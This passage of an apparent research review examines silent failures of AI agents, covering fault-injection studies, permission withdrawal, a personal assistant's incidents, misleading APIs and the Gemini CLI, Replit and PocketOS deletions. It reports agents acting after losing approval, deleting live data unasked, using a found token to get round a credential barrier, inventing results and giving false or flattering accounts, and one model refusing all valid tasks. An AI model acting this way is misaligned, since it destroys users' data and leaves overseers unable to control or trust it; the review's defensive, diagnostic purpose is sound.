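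Woo and colleagues added this last form to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. Success on ToolMaze's signalled faults rose by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but there was no measurable gain on a second benchmark. The notes told the model what to do, so the results measure how well models follow advice rather than how well they diagnose errors. The software selected the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's signalled errors.

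The notes had the largest effect on coding agents that had lost access to a data service, though the test covered only six tasks with two models. With the notes, the agents made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the notes, they reported it in seven runs and kept requesting the data, and in five runs they wrote a results file that they must have made up.

Copying this method carries two risks. For temporary errors, the note says that trying again should work, so an agent could make a second payment if the first one went through. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting this advice to actions that are safe to repeat. The second risk is that the note exists only in the text the engine sends to the model, so an auditor with only the harness's conversation history would not see the words the agent acted on. The engine keeps a separate log of these changes, which the company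 would also have to save.

### When permission is withdrawn during a task

A refusal tells the agent that its access has changed, but access often changes without any signal. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models tasks such as updating records, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first step, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid permission.

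| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs that Anthropic's own filters blocked.

The first column overstates the agents' disobedience, because in 22 of the 36 cases without a signal they had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, their ordinary tools would have revealed it, but four of the models still went ahead in eight to 13 of those cases. The status tool helped mainly when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Qwen never did.

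In 12 of Qwen's 15 violations after a notice, the notice came too late because Qwen had already sent the final request together with the preparatory one. The service therefore has to check permission at the moment it makes the change. A standard customer-service benchmark that Santos-Grueiro adapted gave full credit to all 13 changes that agents completed after they had lost approval, so its scores would not have revealed the problem.

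In a coding experiment, agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the result, but lost their approval for the live system partway through the task. Their instructions named a test system as an approved alternative. When the live system refused the update, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. None had checked the status before trying the live system. When the live system didn't check permissions, they published to it in all 12 runs.

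A separate approval allowed the use of the test system. But a log might show the same sequence, a refusal followed by another route, when an agent restores its own access or gets around a block, as some agents did in the experiments on honest reporting. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs to know which approval, if any, covered the second route.

How often agents ask for permission depends partly on their instructions. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, has four settings for handling a refusal. In two of them, the agent either asks the user for access or suggests a way to continue without it. In the other two, the system works out which permissions are needed and either waits for the user to approve them or grants them automatically. Granting them automatically would produce very few reports of refused access, but the low number would not be good evidence of control.

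An agent can also avoid violations by doing very little. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only four of 215 cases where the system had flagged a problem. But it refused to act in all 54 cases where nothing was wrong, often because it required another check that it had no way to make.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) is designed to measure whether an agent stops when ordered to and whether it tells the user about the order. The order to halt arrives after the agent's first or second command. The test then counts any further commands and checks whether the final message mentions the order. If an agent stops without explanation, the user has to guess why the work is unfinished.

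Withdrawing access also doesn't remove data that the agent has already read. If the personnel assistant loads a salary record at 10:00 and loses access at 10:05, it may still have the figure in its conversation at 10:10. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that controlling later use of such data requires separate measures. A log of refused requests wouldn't show whether the assistant used the figure after losing access.

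### What a fault test leaves out

The injector that Iannillo and colleagues built can't truncate a response, leave out some of the results or change the data format. This is a serious gap because partial data caused the most fabrication in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Iannillo and colleagues' experiments also provide almost no evidence about temporary outages, because only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent. The number was this low partly because the software triggered intermittent faults less often than expected from the bug reports.

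Simulated tools are also simpler than real ones. All 270 tools in ToolMaze are simulated, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations don't cover cases where an error in one service causes failures in others. In Li's main experiments, agents could ask an operator who always gave the right answer after 15 minutes. At a real bank, the operator might be asleep or might check the same out-of-date account page as the agent.

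A small change to the instructions can also make results out of date. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, the duplicate rate for faults that agents could resolve by checking rose from 12% to 22%. Among the weaker models, it rose from 29% to 51%. Removing information about delays from the tool descriptions raised the overall rate from 22% to 34%.

Even an added safeguard can increase duplicate actions. Li tested one that told agents it would check before repeating an action. GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator less often and relied on the safeguard, which couldn't detect slow requests. The model's duplicate rate for those requests rose from 50% to 71%.

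AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least once a month. A monthly schedule alone could leave an agent untested for weeks after someone edits its prompt, so the company should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, prompt, tool descriptions or harness, and record which version of each it tested.

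## Observation of deployed agents and live APIs

Fault tests contain only the faults someone thought to inject. Studies of deployed agents, and of the live services they call, can reveal failures nobody planned, how long they last and who notices them. Few such studies exist, and most cover one system or one collection of tools. These studies are better at revealing kinds of failure than at estimating how common each kind is.

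### Eight weeks with one assistant

The most detailed study, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), follows a personal assistant that runs on a single Mac. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which summarise notes and news and send the results to the owner's phone. The study describes 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in which the assistant failed while its automated checks showed no problem. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 "governance checks" on its configuration and rules. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

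In one incident, a malformed character broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error message to the same output channel as the data, so the next step saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as material for the digest. Another model, instructed to find themes across the material, wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received it as an ordinary digest.

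The server returned an error, so the failure was signalled at first. It became unsignalled one step later, when the error text arrived as ordinary data. The most important repair was a single operator that sent error messages to a separate channel.

In another failure, a function looked for a file in three places, didn't find it, logged that it was switching to an unfiltered mode, and carried on. Nobody read the log line, and the problem lasted five days. The tests passed because they assumed the same wrong file locations. The broken component seems to have been the program that reviews the assistant's own output. A follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), describes a five-day failure of that program with the same cause. During that failure, the program examined three disabled jobs and logged each daily run as a success.

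Some logs lost information a reader would have needed. An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a backup model provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included this cause, but three layers of software each removed part of the explanation.

In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup to an external drive. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the logs recorded as normal. A failure record therefore needs separate entries for "nothing found" and "access denied".

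In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file that, unknown to it, controlled the assistant's background mode. From then on it answered every message with a code meaning nothing needed attention, and the messaging software removed the code before delivery. The agent's conversation history would have contained a reply to every message, but the owner received none. A record of what an agent told people should therefore be made at the point of delivery.

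### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed. The 70% figure is approximate, and Wu warns that it may reflect an unusually attentive owner.

Wu then examined whether the governance checks in place at the time could have caught each of the first 15 incidents. The checks could have given partial warning of two and fully caught none. In 12 cases, no check covered that kind of problem. Checks that Wu added afterwards would block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases (87%), though that figure may include partial protection. Passing many checks is therefore reasonable evidence that old failures won't return, but weak evidence that new ones won't occur.

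Sixty-seven of the checks had also run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something to see whether a new check would detect it, which is fault injection applied to the monitoring instead of the agent.

All of this evidence comes from one system with one owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the assistant, and no independent reviewer took part. Claude also co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incident reports and code are public, so outsiders can check the counts, but judgements about causes are harder to verify. The sample leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so the failures that went undetected longest may be missing.

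### Automating the reader

The follow-up paper reports an attempt to automate the owner's reading. Five fixed rules check the assistant's output for warning signs, such as error codes in a news summary. If a rule matches, a language model examines the text and must quote the passage it flags. Software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text word for word.

In offline tests, the fixed rules caught all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four good outputs, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. In 12 days of live use with alerts switched on, the program raised no alerts. Wu had committed in advance to reporting live precision as undefined if this happened, so that an absence of alerts would not be presented as perfect precision. Nobody found a failure in that period that the program should have caught, so the live trial provides little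 evidence about whether it works.

Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, 16 left no text for such a program to read, for instance because a step was missing and a job never ran. A person can notice that a digest hasn't arrived, which may help explain why reading the output worked so well for the owner. A program can detect the same thing only if the record includes what should have happened, such as a list of the jobs due each day.

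The reviewing program also had ten silent failures. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported that the document was cut off. In another, its tests added invented failures to the real history about three times a day for roughly two months, so an outsider who used that history as a failure record would have counted failures that never happened. People found most of the ten problems through audits or by reading the program's reports sceptically.

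### Services that ignore part of a question

The assistant's failures mostly began in its own software, but outside services can also mislead an agent without returning an error. Agents usually reach these services through an API (application programming interface), which one program uses to request data or actions from another. In one example from *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), four requests to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer all returned a success status.

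| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service expects a comma in the range, so "51,200" means from 51 to 200 employees. It doesn't recognise "vice_president" and returns nothing, as if no such people existed. A hyphen in the range gives the same count as no range, so the service ignored the filter. This is probably the more dangerous mistake, because an empty result might make someone suspicious, while 160,884 people look like a good answer.

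To find more cases, Li and colleagues compared requests without a given filter, with a valid value for it, and with a slightly altered value, such as a synonym or a different separator. The service recognized the altered value if the result matched the one for the valid value, and ignored it if the result matched the one for no filter. They left out filters that made no difference even with a valid value, so they may have missed some that the service always ignores.

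Researchers tested 219 altered values on services from 27 vendors. The outcome depended on how the service had published its rules. When the rule was in the service's schema, a machine-readable description of the requests it accepts, all 111 unacceptable values produced an error, but when the rule appeared only in text written for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. These totals exclude altered values that the services interpreted correctly.

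The requests in this comparison went through Monid, a company that gives customers access to many vendors' services through one connection. Monid's software produced 110 of the 111 errors by checking requests against the schema, so those requests never reached the vendors. The experiment shows that an intermediary can enforce a published rule, but not how the vendors would have handled the same mistakes.

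Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors rather than favourable to Monid, but it is also good publicity for Monid that its software catches nearly every error. They have released the data, with an identifier for each call. The sample covers only read-only services that cost at most two cents per call, so it can't show how often payments or bookings fail in this way.

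A separate audit, which doesn't depend on Monid, covered 2,501 API descriptions from a public directory. They contained 721,320 parameters, the fields that a caller can fill in. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any rule that a machine could check, and 40.1% of the documents stated at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema. These figures describe only the documentation, and a service might still return a proper error when a caller breaks an unpublished rule.

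The form of an error also affects how an agent can respond. Monid's messages named the faulty parameter and listed the accepted values, so an agent could correct its request or explain the problem. The 14 errors from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

### What the agents told users

Li and colleagues also gave 12 language models ordinary search tasks with these services. One parameter was a person's department, and its description gave a single example, "executive", out of at least 18 accepted terms. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the accepted terms to the schema, the models chose an unaccepted term in none of 89 attempts.

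In 94 longer runs, the agent's search ended with no results because of such a mistake. The agent tried another term in only 11 of them and never found one that worked. In one run it removed the department filter, received more than 42 million results, and then went back to guessing.

In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. It invented a figure in another 12%. One model produced most of the invented figures, including a claim that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after the search had returned nothing. Most answers included some caveat, which is better than false certainty, but the user has less information than the agent for working out what went wrong.

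In tests with two other vendors, no search came back empty because it used a term the service didn't accept. One service had not documented its language codes, but the models already knew standard codes such as "en" for English. The other, a car search, described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and received plausible listings for the wrong kind of car.

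The failure in the car search is hard to spot in a log because the request was valid and the service answered it correctly. A reviewer has to compare the request with the user's words, so the failure record has to contain both. To detect a filter that a service ignores, a company can repeat the search without the filter and save both result counts. Matching counts are a reason to investigate, although a working filter may exclude nothing.

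### Data that never reaches the agent

An agent can also lose data in the software between it and a service. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looks for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs that agents can use. Each connection has an API and a wrapper, a small program that translates between the API and the agent. The paper reports 91 confirmed failures from 198 test cases on 15 of the tools, and traces 52 to the APIs and 25 to the wrappers.

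The most common problem was missing data. The website of AMPSphere, a database of small proteins that may kill microbes, shows the estimated probability that each protein does so, but the API leaves it out. The API of ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, includes which submissions contributed to a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops this information. If a company logs only what the agent received, the trace won't show that the field existed, which is another reason to record a response where it leaves the service.

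Sometimes the agent misread data that had arrived intact. Another database reports statistical significance as $-10\log_{10}Q$, where a smaller $Q$ means stronger evidence. A score of 50 means $Q$ is 0.00001, but the agent described the number as a general confidence score. Mistakes like this were rare among the confirmed failures.

A language model first searched the documentation for likely faults, and Singh and colleagues then chose tools with faults that they could investigate. The tests therefore don't show that scientific tools in general fail 46% of the time (91 of 198 tests), and the researchers warn against treating the proportions as typical. They also report that the agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often failed to mention incomplete results. They give no count for this, so it isn't clear how many of the 91 failures would have misled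 a user.

### When every call succeeds

Even if every tool does what the agent asked, the result can be wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid for a flight and has no trip.

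They list eight such problems, along with what a tool would have to offer to prevent each one.

| Problem | Example | What the tool would need |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice after a confirmation is lost | A way to recognise a repeated request |
| Missing effect | The agent completes an order, but the payment never went through | A reliable answer about what happened |
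| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never happened | The same answer, before the refund |
| Residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't cancel the flight | A cancellation that works, or a temporary booking |
| Premature effect | The agent sends a job offer, and a manager then refuses approval | A preview or a temporary hold |
| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels | A way to track which actions depend on the reservation |
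| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | Control over the order of changes |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

An auditor checking for these problems would need much of the same information. To see how much of it servers supply, Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools in July 2026 from servers in the official Model Context Protocol registry. The protocol has four optional yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether it is safe to call repeatedly, and whether it deals with the outside world. Servers supplied at least one hint for 74% of the tools, but the share was 52.8% without one publisher that accounted for 45% of the collection.

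Even with all four hints, an auditor can't find out whether a particular payment went through or how to reverse it. A tool may offer its own ways to do both, but the auditor then has to learn how each tool works. The researchers called none of the tools, so the census covers what tools declare, not how they behave.

### What teams monitor and test

Wu's assistant probably had far more automated checks than most deployed agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers.

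In 68% of cases, these agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and about half served the company's own employees. A person can realistically review ten steps, but not hundreds. If a tool returned only half the data, though, a reviewer who checks only the answer may still miss the failure. In two of the interviewed teams, a language model scored each answer, and experts reviewed the low-scoring ones along with a random sample of the others. The random sample is important because a fabricated answer can easily get a high score.

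The data are from April to November 2025, and many participants came through the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed rates.

There is less evidence about how many teams keep traces. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by JetBrains, which sells software to programmers. In it, 48% of respondents said they or their company had used tracing or similar monitoring features in tools for building agents. To evaluate their AI features, 58% tested them by hand, 42% relied on user feedback or data from live use, and 23% built automated evaluations. Ten percent had no formal approach. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, and its purpose is to introduce a JetBrains tracing product. The 48% figure doesn't show how many teams keep traces from live use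 or read them.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that many of the largest AI developers' published safety policies mention logs of prompts and model calls. About half of the policies describe a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Actual practice could be better or worse than the policies describe.

Teams that rely on standard measures, such as error rates, may also miss some failures in live systems. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists seven such failures, including "silent tool degradation."

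More recently, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*. Teams increasingly define their evaluations early and use them to guide development, but they struggle to trust the results. A test can become the definition of correct behaviour simply because it exists. This happened with Wu's missing file, where the tests and the code shared the same wrong assumption.

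Teams also told Lyu and colleagues that an agent's planning and tool use can change when the provider updates the model, even if the team changes nothing. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running because newer ones broke their agents. Suppose a bank's agent starts inventing balances in October. If its traces don't include the exact model version, the bank may be unable to tell whether the model or the account service changed. The agent's clean test results from September may also have come from a different model.

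## Incident reports

Most failures of deployed agents never become public. Those that do tend to be the ones that destroyed something, because the person who lost it wrote about it online. In three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, a coding agent destroyed data after an ordinary fault: a failed command to create a folder, an empty result from a database query, and mismatched credentials. The public accounts describe the damage well but are much weaker on the original fault and how long it took anyone to notice.

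### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new folder. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, according to *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), a news article stored in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

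According to Vanlightly's account of the transcript in *Remediation*, the agent then issued its move commands, listed the old folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete. That check was useless because the old folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or disappeared.

According to Slashdot, the user noticed in the same session, when he couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. He asked the agent to undo the move, but it took several failed searches before the agent acknowledged that the files were gone.

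How the files disappeared is still in dispute. Anuraag Gupta, in an analysis he wrote with the help of AI, argued that Windows renames a file when the destination folder doesn't exist, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before. Programmers disputed this on Hacker News, in a discussion copied by the site frontpage. One pointed out that the last file should have survived under the new name, but the transcript shows no such file. Another wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name. A third suspected that the first command failed because the new folder was outside the area where the harness let the agent work, and asked what the error had been.

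The exit code and error text of that first command would have helped most. They would show whether the command reported its failure, and a harness that stopped on any code other than success would have prevented the loss. The command may also have returned an error that the agent never received. A programmer in the same discussion describes coding tools that didn't tell the model whether a command had failed, or that cut its output too short to be useful.

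Listing the contents of the new folder would also have exposed the problem. But the agent said in its final message that its security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, the harness would have had to do this check.

### Replit and the empty database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with a coding agent from Replit. According to SaaStr's published account, the agent had direct access to the live database while developing the app, and Lemkin hadn't realised that the development and live versions shared it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capitals. The agent's queries then came back empty, and it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies.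 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion.

Lemkin found the records gone when he returned to the project, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Hackaday (2025) quotes the agent's explanation that the database "appears empty" and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data." The agent also admitted that it had run the command itself without permission.

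SaaStr describes this as an attempt at concealment. That may be right, but the message alone doesn't establish it, because the text the model received may no longer have included the agent's earlier command. A log of the model's input would show whether it did. Replit could fix a missing history in its software, but if the agent hid something it could still read, someone else would need to check its reports.

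The agent then made a second false statement, which could have done more harm than the first. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, so it may have guessed. The agent stated its claim as fact, and SaaStr believes this nearly prevented the recovery.

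Hackaday also falsely reported that Replit had no rollback features and that "everything was lost", presumably because the agent had said so. Fast Company credits Replit with recovering the data, while Fortune and Gizmodo credit Lemkin.

The original fault is the least documented part of the incident. Gizmodo's account comes from screenshots in which the agent said it had "panicked" after detecting what looked like an empty database. Without the queries and responses, an outsider can't tell whether the data was already missing, the agent had searched in the wrong place, or the empty result was correct. Masad promised a postmortem to establish what had happened.

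Two other log entries would have shortened the delays. The database could have recorded the deletion, with the number of rows removed and the session responsible, and alerted Lemkin before he came back to the project. A list of available restore points, taken from the backup system rather than the agent, would have immediately disproved the claim about rollbacks.

Replit responded within days by separating development databases from live ones, adding a one-click restore and giving the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't truly enforce a code freeze.

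### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS provides software to car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch on 24 April 2026 during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched the code for a way to do this and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task.

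One request deleted the live database and its recent backups, which were stored on the same volume. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, so someone noticed the deletion within about a day. When asked, the agent admitted in writing that it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive command without permission, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. It is unclear whether the agent would have mentioned the deletion unprompted.

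Some customers lost access to reservations and customer records while PocketOS worked to restore its service. Railway later said it had recovered the data and patched the outdated part of its API used for the deletion.

OpenAI measured this behaviour in test agents that ran into access barriers and looked for a way around them, but here the stakes were high. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stopped it by reading a log. A record made beforehand of what the token allowed would have been more useful. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token permitted this kind of access. An alert when the credentials failed might also have brought a person in before the agent looked for another way, provided the agent had to wait for an answer.

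An investigator would need records from two companies to reconstruct the incident. Railway's records could identify the token used in the request and the volume it deleted, but only the agent's trace could show the original mismatch and where the agent found the token.

### How far to trust a confession

In all three incidents the agent eventually wrote a dramatic admission of guilt, which journalists quoted. These admissions are weak evidence of what caused the incidents. The Verge advised readers to take the details of the PocketOS story "with a grain of salt" because the chatbot had supplied some of them. The Gemini agent was guessing when it wrote in its admission that the folder command had "likely failed silently".

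The programmers on Hacker News disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an agent why it did something. One suggested giving a model an invented history of its actions and asking for its reasons, and predicted that it would readily supply some. Another replied that the model can at least read a long conversation faster than a person, and that some tools hide part of that conversation from the user.

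An agent's explanation can help an investigator find the relevant part of the trace, but it can't replace the trace. An incident report should present the two separately, so that nobody records a word like "panicked" from the explanation as the cause of a deletion.

### What a report should contain

Ezell and colleagues argue for a structured way of analysing incidents with AI agents and propose what information the reports should contain. Wu, who cites their work, provides a working example with the rules behind the 22 incident reports on a personal assistant. Before anyone repairs a fault, whoever writes the report must trace the chain of causes from the first event to what the user saw, and reconstruct the timeline, to the minute where the logs allow it. They must also explain why the failure didn't happen earlier, by finding which harmless-looking conditions had come together for the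 first time. Afterwards, the lessons go into the system's automated checks.

The rules also divide the root cause into a trigger that started the failure, an amplifier that spread it, and a concealer that hid it until a person noticed. The three public incidents fit this scheme fairly well:

| | Gemini CLI | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A command to create a folder failed | Database queries came back empty | Credentials didn't match |
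| Amplifier | The agent moved files without checking the destination | The agent could change live data during development | A token allowed the deletion of live data and backups |
| Concealer | The empty source folder looked like success | The agent suggested that something else had cleared the data | None reported |

The concealer, meaning whatever hid the failure, is the most useful addition to failure records. A conventional report on the Gemini incident might recommend a better way to create folders, but the agent would still treat an empty source folder as proof of success the next time a move failed.

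From this experience, Wu suggests adding two fields to those Ezell and colleagues propose: how long the failure was silent and who finally noticed it. Wu argues that for silent failures, engineers learn more from these two fields than from almost anything else in the report. A long silence shows a gap in the monitoring, and knowing who noticed shows how the failure was caught despite that gap. If customers discover most of these failures, for example, the operator's own checks aren't working.

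The publicity around the three incidents shows how easily the first of these fields, the time from deletion to discovery, gets lost. The widely repeated figures about PocketOS were instead how long the deletion took (nine seconds) and how long the disruption lasted (30 hours). SaaStr's account lists the lost records precisely but also omits the time to discovery.

Public databases can also omit what triggered an incident. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The summary omits the credential mismatch and the token, so a researcher searching these summaries for incidents that began with refused access would miss this one. Another entry, OECD's *Google Gemini CLI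 AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), combines the file loss with separate security flaws in the same product. The article in the AI Incident Database dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", but that day was a Saturday.

Linking to the original record partly solves this problem. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Gemini incident, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, links to the user's bug report and to a purported record of the full conversation. Readers can therefore check Anuraag Gupta's explanation against the commands, as the programmers on Hacker News did. Companies may be reluctant to publish traces that contain customers' data, but they could still keep them for an investigator.

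### What incident reports leave out

Three deletions aren't enough to estimate how often agents delete data, because nobody has published how many tasks the same agents completed safely. The amount of coverage is also not a measure of how serious an incident was. The AI Incident Database lists five reports about Replit, where the data was recovered, and one about Gemini CLI, where the files apparently were not. Lemkin was a well-known founder with a large audience, while Anuraag Gupta was experimenting with a test folder. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news sources, so it is unlikely to include a failure that no journalist covers.

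Near misses are largely absent too, though programmers mention plenty of them in passing. In the Hacker News discussion, one programmer describes asking Claude to remove an unused function. Claude deleted the whole file, noticed the mistake and ran a command to undo it. It was the wrong command, and it worked only because the programmer had told Claude to save a version after every step. Others say they used version control to recover work after agents deleted files or discarded saved changes. One writes that this has happened "multiple times" but doesn't matter, because everything has a backup.

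These mistakes could have been as damaging as the public incidents if the backups had been missing, so a company that wants to know how its agent behaves should count them. Some errors are caught before the agent acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission first, though some programmers prefer to let it decide more for itself, partly to save time (Fortune, 2026). When a user refuses permission for a destructive command, the command doesn't run and nobody writes a report, so the operator's own log may be the only record of the refusal.

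The largest gap in incident reports is failures that nobody has noticed. In all three public incidents, the owner eventually looked for something that should have been there, such as a folder or a customer list. If an agent adds up only half of a revenue table, nothing is visibly missing, and the wrong total may stay in a company's accounts for years. Even Wu's collection of silent failures includes only those that someone eventually noticed.

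Even a complete set of reports couldn't be used to count failures. Across the 22 incidents, Wu found at least 28 separate cases in which an error signal never reached a person in a usable form. Legal duties to report serious incidents may add cases that nobody would have posted online, but a company can't report a failure it hasn't found.

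## Tests of whether people and models find failures in logs

A bank could log every failed balance request and learn nothing if nobody finds the failures among thousands of ordinary runs. Wu's personal assistant had one attentive owner, who found about 70% of its silent failures by reading the output. Tests of people and models reviewing agents' work have mostly given less encouraging results.

### False claims of success

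*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tests whether software can spot "false successes" in finished runs, where an agent claims to have done a job that it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card when the airline's database contains no refund. The main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. Code compared each run's final database with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these (36%), the agent's last message claimed that it had done the job.

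Five language models then judged a sample of about 300 runs. Each judge's score is the chance that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. No judge scored above 0.64 with any prompt, even when Advani supplied the full specification of the task. The judges seemed to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, and the best score came from hiding that message.

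A much simpler program scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen before. It counts words and short phrases, and was trained on labelled runs to pick out those that tend to accompany false success. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. However, its score fell to 0.69 or less when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, its score rose back to about 0.8, so a bank would first have to find some false successes of its own.

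The paper's most striking comparison exaggerates the program's advantage over the best judge. If a company reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program reportedly catches 72% of false successes and the judge catches 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's runs and almost half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. The scores of 0.83 for the program and 0.64 for the judge don't depend on how common false successes are, so the program is probably still better.

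In a second test, on agents that manage personal apps, the program scored 0.95 and the judges at most 0.54. Every run had failed, so the test measured only how well they separated runs where the agent reported the failure from runs where it didn't. A judge that correctly labeled every run "not completed" would have scored about 0.5. An operator wouldn't need the program to separate the runs, because these agents recorded their own verdict in a status field.

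### Finding the step that went wrong

To repair an agent, the operator also needs to know where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The reviewer has to name the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best method picked the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

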